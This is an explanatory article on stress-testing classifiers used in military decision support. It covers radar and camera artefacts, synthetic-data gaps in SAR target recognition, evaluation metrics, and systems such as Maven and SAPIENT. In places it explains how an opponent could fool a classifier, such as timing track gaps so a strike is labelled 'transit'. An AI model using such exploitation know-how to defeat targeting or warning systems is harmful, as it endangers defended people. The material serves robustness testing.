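# Adversarial and sensor-artefact stress tests for classifiers in military decision support

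## What a scenario classifier does and what a stress test asks of it

A scenario classifier assigns a whole situation, usually a sequence of observations, to one of a fixed set of labels. In a military headquarters, it might take two minutes of radar returns and camera images of a drone and output the label "reconnaissance", with a score for how strongly the data favour that label. It can be part of a decision support system, which is software that processes data and presents assessments or options to a person who decides. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by whether they describe data, predict outcomes or recommend actions. A scenario label falls between description and prediction, because a label such as "strike" describes a flight path and also forecasts where it will end.

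For decades before machine learning, armed forces used decision support software that followed rules written by people. Newer programs extract statistical patterns from examples and can fail on data that differ from those examples. A stress test degrades or manipulates a classifier's inputs in a controlled way to find where the classifier fails. Stress tests reproduce sensor artefacts, which are features of the data that come from the sensor, its processing or the environment rather than from the observed object. They also reproduce adversarial inputs, which someone has shaped to make the classifier err.

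The simulated benchmark *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five intents for a drone near a guarded building. In transit, the drone crosses the watched area. In reconnaissance, it keeps a position from which it can observe. In a probe, it tests the boundary without committing to an attack. In a strike, it converges on the target, and in an escape, it withdraws.

### From the sensor to the commander

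Suppose a radar picks up the drone at 3 km. The radar measures the delay $\tau$ between a pulse and its echo and computes the range as $c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A delay of 20 microseconds corresponds to 3 km, and a timing error of one microsecond changes the computed range by 150 m. Errors can enter before any software interprets the signal. Rain and birds also return echoes, and an echo that bounces off a wall on its way to the radar travels further, so it can produce a false second drone.

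Detection software then reports an object wherever the signal exceeds a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses faint drones. Where noise and signal overlap in strength, no threshold eliminates both errors. An object classifier attaches a label such as "drone" or "bird", sometimes wrongly, and a tracker joins successive detections into a track. If two drones cross, the tracker may swap their identities, so that each track combines the beginning of one flight with the end of the other. If the radar loses the drone for ten seconds, the tracker may start a new track that shows a drone close to the building with no record of its approach.

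The British Ministry of Defence has published a message format for such results, called SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology). *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) describes sensor modules that process their own raw data and send short reports to a decision-making module, which fuses the reports and raises alerts on the operator's screen. A report may include a confidence that the object is real, one for each possible object class and one for each behaviour, such as "loitering". All three are optional. A sensor module that reports an object class must name the class but can leave out the confidence.

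The probability reported for a behaviour assumes that the most probable object class is correct. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an object that is a person with probability 0.6 and an animal with probability 0.3. If the report adds "crawling" at 0.9, the probability of a crawling person is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. A screen that shows only the 0.9 makes that probability seem much higher to the operator than it is.

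Fusion combines the radar track with camera images, radio detections and perhaps written reports. It can match the wrong items, such as a bird seen by the camera with a drone tracked by the radar. If two sensors' clocks differ by half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second appears in two places 10 m apart. Fusion software can also count the same evidence twice when two reports that look independent come from one sensor. A fused SAPIENT report can list the detections behind it, which at least makes double counting traceable. The British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, acknowledges that AI inside the sensors can produce false alarms and errors, and presents fusion as the remedy. That is plausible where the sensors fail for different reasons, but two cameras in the same fog bank add little to each other.

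The scenario classifier then takes the fused track, perhaps with an image and some text, and returns a label with a confidence, such as "strike, 0.8". Its input already contains every earlier error, and it can add its own by misclassifying a correct track. The display may then omit most of what led to the label, so an operator who sees "strike" may not learn that "probe" came second at 0.15, or that the track had a ten-second gap. The last step is a human decision, which can go wrong through haste, a misread screen or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily).

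### Object labels and scenario labels

An object classifier labels a thing, such as "truck", whereas a scenario classifier labels what is going on, such as "strike". Identifying the object is not enough to identify the scenario, because the same quadcopter can fly any of the five intents. Two strikes may also have no stretch of path in common, since one drone can dive from a height while another flies in slowly between buildings. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a thermal camera from Durham University whose software detects a person and classifies their posture and behaviour. However, "crawling" still describes what a body is doing at that moment, while "strike" describes a purpose.

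The correct label is harder to establish when a classifier identifies purpose rather than type of object. An inspector can confirm that an object is a truck by walking up to it. But a drone that approaches the fence and turns back may have been probing or may have been on a strike that its pilot called off, and the two flight paths can be identical. Simulation avoids this problem because whoever programmed the flight also chose its label.

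Most published robustness tests concern object classifiers, probably for practical reasons. Researchers have large public collections of labelled images, while recordings of real attacks are few and mostly secret. For drones, Chen and colleagues report that the existing multi-sensor datasets mainly serve detection, tracking and localisation, and lack labels for mission intent. Images are also easier to manipulate without changing the correct label. A tester can slightly alter the pixels in a picture of a truck, and everyone will agree that it still shows a truck. But if a tester adds ten minutes of circling to a strike flight, the drone may really have done reconnaissance first, so the label "reconnaissance" is arguably not an error. Tests on object classifiers are still relevant to scenario classifiers, because object labels feed the later steps, but they do not measure how often the scenario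 label will be wrong.

### Decision support in current use

The most prominent system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir develops for the US military. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports, and that an agreement of October 2026 opened it to every Marine unit. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. It also relays a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That averages about one target every four minutes, although many staffs presumably worked in parallel. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exercise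 in Morocco where a person approved the target and an American officer said the decision had taken three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

All of this comes from officials and concerns scale and speed. None of it gives an error rate or establishes whether any part of Maven assigns a scenario label. CBS News describes software that finds patterns and ranks information for commanders, including what to target, but it would be an inference to say that a module inside it labels a drone's intent. That inference has some support, since Nadibaidze and colleagues list predicting adversaries' intent among the potential uses of decision support. They also caution that they could not independently verify public accounts of which technology does what. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes further and remarks that journalists often seem to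 echo Palantir's marketing.

The SAPIENT format is public, but there is little public information on how well the products that use it perform. The Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. The core list of behaviours in the 2023 document includes "walking" and "loitering" but not "probe" or "strike", although later versions can extend it. Some suppliers already offer something closer to a scenario label. DroneShield, a counter-drone company, lists behaviour analysis, a threat level and confidence levels among the features on its product page, *sensor fusion ai*, but the company is the only source for how well they work.

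### Measuring a classifier

Developers fit a classifier to training data and then measure it on test data, which are separate examples not used in the fitting. Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on test data that has not been degraded or manipulated. It can mislead even without a stress test. If 960 of 1,000 flights near the building are transits and ten belong to each of the other four intents, a program that always answers "transit" is 96% accurate but misses every strike.

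For any one label there are two ways to be wrong. A false positive for "strike" is some other flight that received the label "strike", and a false negative is a strike that received some other label. In one case the defenders may shoot down a parcel delivery, in the other they may do nothing while the drone closes in. Precision is the share of "strike" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real strikes that the classifier finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. With $TP$ for correct "strike" labels, $FP$ for false positives and $FN$ for false negatives, it comes to

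$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score over all classes, with equal weight for each. The program that always outputs "transit" gets 0.98 for transit and zero for the other four, so its macro-F1 is about 0.20. Testers who care about rare and dangerous classes therefore report macro-F1 as well as accuracy.

Confidence is the number that a classifier attaches to its label. Many models compute a score $s_k$ for each label $k$ and convert the scores by the formula

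$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula does not ensure that labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right eight times out of ten.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when a model trained on quadcopters in summer has to classify fixed-wing drones in sleet. For deliberate attacks, a tester writes a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A drone pilot, for example, might want the label "transit" for as long as possible, know that the defenders have radar, and be able to change the flight path but not the defenders' software. A result without a threat model is hard to interpret, since any classifier fails against an attacker who can change everything. An attack is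 white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its internal parameters, and black-box if the attacker has access only to its outputs or no access at all.

### Average case, worst case and situations without a label

A tester can measure how often the classifier is right when the data degrade in ordinary ways and when an intelligent opponent chooses the degradation, and can also check what the classifier does with a situation for which it has no label. For a classifier $f$ and an observation $x$ with true label $y$, average performance is the probability that $f(d(x)) = y$ when $d$ is a degradation drawn at random from those expected in service. Worst-case performance is the probability that $f(a(x)) = y$ for every change $a$ that the threat model permits, so an observation counts as a failure if even one permitted change causes an error.

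A test with random gaps in the sensor data and a test in which an opponent chooses the gaps can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a tester takes 100 recorded strikes and cuts a ten-second gap into each radar track, at one of 25 possible positions. In every track, a gap at either of two positions makes classifier A change its label from "strike" to "transit". If the gaps fall at random, A is right 92% of the time. An opponent who knows those positions and can time the gap, for instance by passing behind a hill, can make A fail on all 100 strikes. Classifier B gets the same 20 tracks wrong wherever the gap falls and the other 80 right, so it scores 80% in both tests, and a buyer who looks only at the average under random gaps will choose A.

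B's 80% against the opponent also does not apply to bad weather, because it covers only the changes that the threat model allows, in this case one gap of ten seconds. Wet snow that weakens every echo for an hour is outside that model, and B might label every flight "transit" until the snow stops.

A drone might hover near the fence to relay radio signals for troops elsewhere, which fits none of the five intents. A classifier that must choose one will still do so, possibly with high confidence. Suppose low scores mean a poor fit and the drone gets −6 for transit, −3 for reconnaissance, −7 for probe, −7 for strike and −8 for escape. The formula turns these scores into a confidence of 0.91 for reconnaissance. Scores of 4, 7, 3, 3 and 2 would give the same 0.91, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

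The remedy is abstention, which means withholding a label when the evidence is too weak or too strange. The SAPIENT list of object classes separates these two conditions. Marshall and colleagues reserve "Unknown" for an object that certainly belongs to no listed class, and exclude cases in which the sensor module cannot tell which class the object belongs to. To find out whether a scenario classifier can separate the two conditions, a tester has to fly missions that are missing from the label set, because adding more gaps, noise or hostile changes to the five listed intents will not produce such missions.

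## What high scores on clean synthetic data leave untested

Armed forces often simulate training data because real recordings are few and mostly secret. A dataset can also go out of date when an enemy upgrades a vehicle or changes tactics, as Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*.

Radar classifiers need especially many training examples. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes along a flight path into a detailed image, and a vehicle looks different in that image depending on the viewing direction, the position of its turret and the ground beneath it. An army cannot collect radar images of a foreign tank in every combination of these conditions, but a simulator can generate them quickly. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and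 colleagues (2026) simulated ten vehicles from 720 compass directions and three elevation angles. The resulting 21,600 images took about seven minutes to generate on one graphics card.

### How a simulator makes a labelled sample

To make a synthetic radar image, an operator starts with a 3D model of an object, such as a T-72 tank, and assigns each surface a material with known radar reflectivity. The operator then places the model in a scene, which may be just a patch of rough ground. Software computes how radar waves bounce off the tank and the ground and return to the antenna. This gives an idealised image without noise. A sensor model then blurs the image to the resolution of a particular radar and adds thermal noise, the random signal from the radar's own electronics. Nobody has to label the image by hand, because the operator chose the model and already knows it is a T-72.

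Heslinga and colleagues made synthetic images by placing 3D vehicle models in front of 360-degree background pictures and varying the camera's distance from 10 to 100 m. For a scenario classifier, a program flies a simulated drone along a path written for "probe" or "strike" and labels the track accordingly. The data leaves out anything the programmer did not think of, such as a pilot who changes his mind halfway.

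### Training and test data from one generator

Let $S$ be the distribution of samples that a simulator produces and $R$ the distribution that a classifier $f$ will meet in service. The accuracies on the two are

$$A_S = P_{(x,y)\sim S}\big(f(x)=y\big), \qquad A_R = P_{(x,y)\sim R}\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

A score on simulated test data estimates $A_S$, the classifier's accuracy on simulated images, but a commander depends on $A_R$, its accuracy on real ones. Adding a million simulated test images would make the estimate of $A_S$ more precise but provide no information about $A_R$. If every simulated tank has its turret facing forward, the classifier can learn to rely on that, and its score will not drop, because the test images have the same flaw.

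Even with a good simulator, classifiers can score several points lower on measured images than on simulated ones. In 2026, Camus and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated images with varied ground. The classifiers averaged 93.6% on simulated test images but about 87% on measured ones, although the researchers had made the simulated test images harder with small adversarial changes to imitate the difference between simulated and real images.

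The simulator's assumptions account for part of the gap. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, fed the same 3D models to two simulators and used the same training method for both. One simulator, MOCEM, searches each 3D model for a fixed list of reflecting shapes, such as two plates at a right angle. The other, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce. Classifiers trained on MOCEM images reached 80.6% on measured data, and those trained on Salsa images reached 86.4%. Visual inspection would not have predicted the difference, because both simulators' images were hard to tell from measured ones.

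Simulated scenes can also be too regular. Radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and perfectly flat ground return in an unnaturally orderly way. In their 2026 study, Camus and colleagues got 79.4% accuracy on measured data after training on images with flat ground, 86.4% with the best of nine rough surfaces, and 77.9% with these bounces left out. Someone who also tested on simulated images with flat ground would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

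A partial safeguard for scenario data is to hold out whole trajectory programs, so that no program contributes flights to both the training and test sets. This prevents the classifier from scoring well by memorising a program's flight patterns, but both sets still share the simulator's physics.

### The MOCEM study

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) re-examined an earlier success in automatic target recognition (ATR), the classification of objects such as vehicles from sensor data. A group led by Inkawhich had trained classifiers only on simulated radar images. The classifiers scored 91% on measured images, or almost 95% when the group averaged several models.

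That group had used a public dataset called SAMPLE, which pairs simulated with measured images of ten vehicles. Its makers modelled the same individual vehicles that the radar recorded, using notes and photographs from the recording campaign. They also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the paired simulated image. Nobody could do this in the field, because choosing the matching simulated image requires knowing what the vehicle is.

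Camus and colleagues kept the training images and methods but made the test more realistic by restoring the original, unshifted images and adding measured images of other variants of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. The best accuracy fell from 91% to 49%.

Since both changes came at once, we can't tell from the 49% how much each one lowered the score. In a further run, the researchers shifted the training images at random by up to five pixels, so that position was no longer a useful clue. One method, which had scored 89.5% on the original test and 47% on the modified one, then scored 66% on the modified test. Alignment therefore seems to explain a good part of that method's drop, and the variants may explain much of the rest.

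The researchers then built a less accurate training set with MOCEM, which their employer, Scalian DS, develops for the French defence ministry. They took one 3D model per vehicle from the internet and did not correct its errors. The model of a Soviet truck was 40 cm too long and had no front winch, and an anti-aircraft gun pointed the wrong way. They tested the methods on measured images from all directions in MSTAR, a public collection that US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%. The best of the ten methods scored 27%, or 54% with random shifts. Training had converged well every time, so the failure could not be seen in the training figures.

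Changing the training method raised accuracy on MSTAR to 75%. The new method combined adversarial training, which alters the training images slightly in ways computed to mislead the model, with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random in the hope that the range includes real conditions. Settings such as background brightness strongly affect accuracy. With a smaller model and no randomisation, accuracy was 43% when the background was close to its true level and 26% when it was too faint. Randomising the settings gave 50% and removed the need to guess the right level.

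The 75% and 49% scores are not directly comparable, because both the training and test images differed. Camus and colleagues also ran a like-for-like comparison on five vehicles, with 386 simulated training images for each approach. Their approach reached 64%, while the older methods reached at most 46%, or 55% with random shifts. The older methods had the advantage of SAMPLE's 3D models, which still matched the real vehicles in 60% of the test images.

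Classifiers trained on measured data also do worse on variants missing from their training set. Those trained on measured images of one T-72 recognised that variant 93% of the time and other T-72s 72% of the time. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Most of this loss does not appear in the usual MSTAR test, which uses the same vehicles in the same configuration as in training. The test also includes only the ten kinds of vehicle used in training, so a classifier can score well on it and still label a bus as a tank.

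### The Air Force experiment

A US Air Force experiment found a larger failure when the viewpoint changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* relays Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of the experiment. A target recognition program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

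Under the new conditions, 25% of the program's answers were correct, while the confidence it assigned to its answers was 90%. Simpson said only that its accuracy under the original conditions was good, and gave no figure. If 90% was the typical confidence of a single answer, a rule that discarded every answer with confidence below 80% would have let most of the errors through.

This evidence is thin. The number of images and the list of classes are unpublished, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. It is also unclear whether any of the training data was simulated. Simpson blamed the use of the wrong training data rather than the algorithm, which fits the MOCEM results, but his account cannot establish which change caused the poor performance.

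### Backgrounds that give away the class

Shortcut learning happens when a classifier relies on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the object. This can happen with MSTAR because each vehicle stood in the same place for the training and test images, so a classifier can recognise the patch of ground instead of the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that relying on the background hardly lowers the standard score, since the backgrounds in the two sets are correlated.

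*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects earlier measurements of how much classifiers rely on the background. A network trained on the background alone reached over 40% accuracy, where guessing among ten vehicles would give about 10%. Removing the background from the images reduced another trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because images without a background look unnatural, but swapping in a different background, which keeps the image looking natural, still reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%. Networks given only the vehicle reached 97%, so the vehicle carries enough information for recognition, but ordinary training does not make a classifier rely on the vehicle when the background works just as well.

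In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a shortcut. They shrank MSTAR images of eight classes to 32 by 32 pixels and split them at random into 6,626 for training and 2,840 for testing. Their classifier was a tensor network, a model that represents a very large table of numbers as a chain or tree of small tables. It scored 99.05% on the unaltered images.

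They then drew one noise pattern for each class and multiplied the background pixels of every image in that class by it. With $x_{i,k}$ for pixel $k$ of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its class, the altered pixel is

$$\bar{x}_{i,k} = x_{i,k}\, n_{y_i,k} \quad \text{for } k \text{ in the background},$$

where each factor $n_{y,k}$ is a random number near 1. Pixels on the vehicle stayed as they were, and the change was barely visible. A classifier trained on the altered images scored 99.86% on altered test images and 82.18% on the original ones. Out of 2,840 test images, that is about 4 errors against 506, compared with 27 for the classifier without the shortcut. The planted pattern thus raised the score on matching test data while making the classifier much worse at recognising vehicles.

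Altering a single pixel produced a smaller version of the effect. When the pixel's brightness depended on the class, accuracy was 99.3% on altered images and 92.68% on originals. Scharf and colleagues could find the pixel without any clean data by computing how much information each pixel shares with the rest of the model; the altered pixel scored far above the others. The same measure suggested that their original classifier mostly ignored the background. This fits poorly with the earlier findings on MSTAR, and a test with swapped backgrounds would have been a stronger check.

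MSTAR's images are real radar measurements, so shortcuts also occur in measured data. A simulator can remove the background shortcut by choosing backgrounds independently of the vehicle, but it can just as easily introduce others, for instance if every simulated strike starts from the same corner of the map.

### Why matching features is not enough

Simulated data can match real data perfectly on the distribution of each feature, such as a drone's speed or height, and on the correlations between pairs of features, even when the two datasets do not overlap at all. Checking both is an obvious precaution before trusting a score, but it can miss this difference.

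Suppose that three features of a strike can each be $+1$ or $-1$, for example fast or slow, high or low, and from the east or from the west. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent coin tosses. The third is $x_3 = x_1x_2$ in the simulation and $x_3 = -x_1x_2$ in reality. In both datasets, each feature is $+1$ half of the time and every pair is uncorrelated. For example, $E[x_1x_3] = E[x_1^2x_2] = E[x_2] = 0$ in the simulation, and $E[x_1x_3] = -E[x_2] = 0$ in reality. But the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is $+1$ for every simulated strike and $-1$ for every real one, so a classifier that had learnt to recognise strikes by this product would miss all the real ones.

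Particle physicists routinely compare the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neural network's labels can change even when both stay nearly intact. The researchers searched for changes to simulated particle collisions that would have this effect. The changes flipped 89% of the labels on average on a task with 30 features, and 67.5% on one with 87. "Nearly intact" is partly a matter of judgement, because the researchers had no fixed threshold and relied in part on visual inspection.

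They were looking for the worst case, though, and a simulator's accidental errors may do much less harm. They trained a second network to detect the altered collisions, and it accepted real collisions about as often as unaltered simulated ones. They concluded that deviations of this kind probably cannot explain on their own why networks do worse on real data.

Visible differences between simulated and real data can be harmless. Heslinga and colleagues plotted the internal features of a vehicle detector trained on both simulated and real photographs. The two kinds formed clearly separate groups, yet the detector performed well on the real photographs. In another of their experiments, a classifier learnt to recognise dummy unexploded bombs on the seabed from simulated sonar data. It did almost as well on measured bombs as on simulated ones when given sonar images, but much worse on the measured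 ones when given plots of frequency against viewing angle. How much a flaw in the simulation matters therefore depends on which part of the data the classifier uses, so comparing the datasets alone cannot determine it.

### When synthetic data helps

Synthetic data can still be useful for training. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find and name 15 kinds of military vehicle and tested it on 449 real photographs. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well it both finds vehicles and names them. Their synthetic data included renderings of 3D models and images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they had adapted to each kind of vehicle with the same few real photographs.

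| Training images | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and diffusion images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Training on the 3D renderings alone gave a score of only 26.6, but adding them to real photographs raised the score by 15 points with eight photographs per vehicle and by 5 points with 24. The synthetic images thus helped most when real ones were scarcest, but could not replace them. The test photographs came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, so the gains may be different for a small, half-hidden vehicle seen from a drone.

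Variety in the synthetic images also matters. Heslinga and colleagues reduced one kind of variety at a time in their renderings, such as backgrounds, paint or viewing angles, and each reduction lowered the score on real photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues found that diffusion images tended to show vehicles from the front regardless of the text prompt. Using outlines taken from 3D models corrected this and raised the score by 5 points when diffusion images were combined with eight real photographs per vehicle. With 24 photographs per vehicle, the gain was about 2 points, roughly the size of the variation between runs.

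Training on synthetic data can even work better than training on measured data of the wrong variant. In the 2022 MOCEM study, Camus and colleagues reached 77% on the T-72 without any measured training images, compared with 72% for classifiers trained on measured images of a different T-72. The training methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

The French group's later results on MSTAR are better still, at 87% to 88%. They may be slightly optimistic, because the group has reported results on the same test images since 2022 and in 2026 used its score on them to help choose a simulator setting. In their 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues mention similar results on a second measured dataset, which the team that trained the classifiers had never seen, but give no figures. They also suggest that real measurements are more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking a classifier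 than for training it. The Dutch results with photographs suggest the opposite, since a handful of real images made an enormous difference. Radar and photographs may differ in this respect, but no experiment has yet compared the two under the same conditions.

There is much less evidence for whole situations. Heslinga and colleagues simulated the liberation of a village and compared the simulated soldiers' movements with a recording of a Dutch military exercise. They trained a simple tool on the simulated data to predict how much longer the operation would take. The tool tended to predict better when the simulated soldiers moved more like the real ones, but the correlation was weak, and the recording covered a single exercise in one village.

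## Sensor artefacts: how they arise and how they are simulated

Most sensor artefacts have a known physical cause, so a tester can add them to clean data. The tester can then strengthen an artefact in numbered steps, called severity levels, and measure how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls.

### Visible and infrared cameras

A picture is blurred when light from one point in the scene lands on several pixels, because the lens is out of focus or because something moved during the exposure. The usual model is convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If $x$ is the sharp image and $h$ the set of weights, called the kernel, the blurred image is

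$$b(u) = \sum_v h(v)\,x(u-v), \qquad \sum_v h(v) = 1.$$

The weights form a round spot for poor focus and a line for motion. Suppose a drone 40 cm wide crosses the view at 20 metres per second, at a distance where each pixel covers 10 cm. Its sharp image is only four pixels wide, and during an exposure of 10 milliseconds it moves 20 cm, or two pixels. The smear alters its outline considerably, so a classifier may take it for a bird.

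Turbulence also blurs images, because pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts. Edges ripple in a short exposure, and in a long one the ripples merge into a blur. The distortion varies across the image and from one frame to the next, so a parked truck seen over hot ground may appear to move. A single blur kernel cannot reproduce this variation.

In low light, the main problem is noise. Each pixel counts the electrons that incoming photons release. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next (photon noise). The electronics add an error of their own when they read the pixel, with a standard deviation of $r$ electrons (read noise). The two are independent, so their variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

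$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}.$$

With 1,000 signal electrons and a read noise of 10 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is $1000/\sqrt{1100}$, or about 30. With 10 signal electrons it is $10/\sqrt{110}$, or about 0.95, so the noise is slightly larger than the signal. With photon noise alone, the same loss of light would reduce the ratio only from 32 to 3. Noise this strong can hide a faint drone or produce a clump of grain that looks like one.

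Too much light causes saturation. A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, and once it is full, brighter light no longer changes its value. A reflection of the sun, or a hot engine in an infrared image, then becomes a white patch without detail. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) added simulated glare from water to drone images of people in need of rescue. At the strongest setting, one detector's false alarms on one of the two datasets rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%.

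Some defective pixels stay black, and others are stuck at full brightness. Testers often imitate them with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. *SenseBench* (2026) uses such scattered extreme values to represent both sensor malfunctions and transmission errors. However, a defective pixel stays in the same place in every frame. In an infrared image of the sky, a stuck pixel can resemble a distant drone, and when the camera pans, the false drone seems to move with it. Salt-and-pepper noise does not reproduce this effect if it is generated anew for each frame.

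Infrared cameras depend on differences in temperature, so a vehicle can almost vanish around dawn and dusk, when it can be as warm as the ground beneath it. The rest of the image still looks normal. Adding noise or blur to a daytime recording does not reproduce this loss of contrast.

Compression removes detail to save storage or bandwidth. The JPEG format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards the finest variations within each. This matters little for a truck that fills the frame, but small objects cover only a few blocks. *AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, 2026) describes a collection of bird and drone recordings in which 68% of the objects are between 8 and 16 pixels across. Compression can remove the few details that distinguish a bird from a drone. Video formats store many frames only as changes from earlier ones, so a brief loss of data can leave a smear that lasts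 until the next complete frame.

### Synthetic aperture radar

Each pixel of a SAR image combines echoes from many small reflectors, such as stones or blades of grass. The echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on the reflectors' exact distances from the sensor, so even a uniform field appears as a grain of bright and dark pixels called speckle. A second image from exactly the same position would show the same grain if nothing had moved, but the electronic noise would differ.

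Speckle is multiplicative, which means that it fluctuates more where the image is brighter. *SARMAE* (2025) uses a common model, in which the true brightness $\bar I$ is multiplied by a random factor $n$ from a gamma distribution:

$$I = \bar I\, n, \qquad E[n] = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(n) = \frac{1}{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of looks, the independent images of the same scene that the processor averages. The typical fluctuation is therefore $1/\sqrt{L}$ of the brightness, which *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) calculates as about 25% for 16 looks and 5% for 400. With a single look it is 100%. More looks give a smoother image but usually reduce resolution. Strong speckle can break up a vehicle's outline or produce bright points that resemble reflections from metal edges.

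According to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), researchers typically test robustness to noise by adding Gaussian noise to the MSTAR vehicle images. This noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, so it resembles the radar's thermal noise more than speckle. Gamma noise is closer to speckle, but it is still an approximation if the software draws it separately for each pixel. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) acknowledges that noise of this kind reproduces neither the correlation of speckle between neighbouring pixels nor the full imaging process.

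Layover is a displacement caused by height. The radar places each echo according to its distance, and the top of a turret is closer to an aircraft's radar than the ground directly below the turret, so the image shows the top shifted towards the radar. For a radar beam pointing at an angle $\psi$ below the horizontal, a point at height $h$ above flat ground shifts by $h \tan\psi$. A point 3 m up shifts by 0.8 m at 15 degrees and by 3 m at 45 degrees. The same tank's bright points may therefore be arranged differently at angles other than the one a classifier was trained on.

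Filtering a finished image cannot reproduce layover, because the shift depends on heights that the image does not contain. The tester needs a 3D model and a radar simulator. Ordinary image manipulations can also produce impossible radar images. For example, a radar shadow always points away from the radar, so rotating the image by 90 degrees puts the shadow where it could not fall. *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) cites such damage to shadows, layover and bright points as a reason not to rely on manipulation methods developed for photographs.

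SAR images also lose focus when the processor uses the wrong flight path. An error $\delta$ in the distance to the object changes the phase of the echo by $4\pi\delta/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an error of less than 4 mm shifts the phase by a quarter of a cycle. A constant error does little harm, but one that varies along the path smears the image. For radars on cars, *A Low-Complexity PFA-Based Autofocus Algorithm for Automotive SAR* (2026) describes positioning errors as inevitable, because the navigation systems are neither accurate nor fast enough.

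If the object moves, its image can smear in the same way, and a vehicle may appear beside the road it is driving on. Autofocus software estimates the phase error, often by searching for the correction that makes the image sharpest. *Autofocus Method for Human-Body Imaging under Respiratory Motion Using Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2026) points out that a method that assumes one common error may fail when several objects move differently, as the vehicles in a convoy might.

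### Tracking radar

A tracking radar misses an object when the echo is too weak to stand out from the noise. The power of the echo is proportional to $\sigma/R^4$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the object reflects and $R$ is its distance. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets* (Morales and Habibi, 2025) uses this relation to decide which points to delete from car-radar recordings. Its strongest setting lowers the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. By the same relation, a radar that could just detect a certain drone at 3 km would then detect it only within $3/10^{1/4} \approx 1.7$ km. If the drone approached at 20 metres per second, the defenders would lose more than a minute of warning.

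The points that remain also become less accurate. Morales and Habibi scale the measurement error as $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$, so a tenfold drop in SNR makes the error about three times larger, and a straight flight can look like a zigzag.

Clutter consists of unwanted echoes from the ground, rain, waves or birds. It appears in the data as extra detections, which a simple simulation scatters evenly over the area. Real clutter is less even, since birds fly in flocks and trees stand in rows. A classifier might mistake a flock for a group of drones. Detection software may also raise its threshold over the trees to suppress false alarms, and so miss a drone that flies in front of them.

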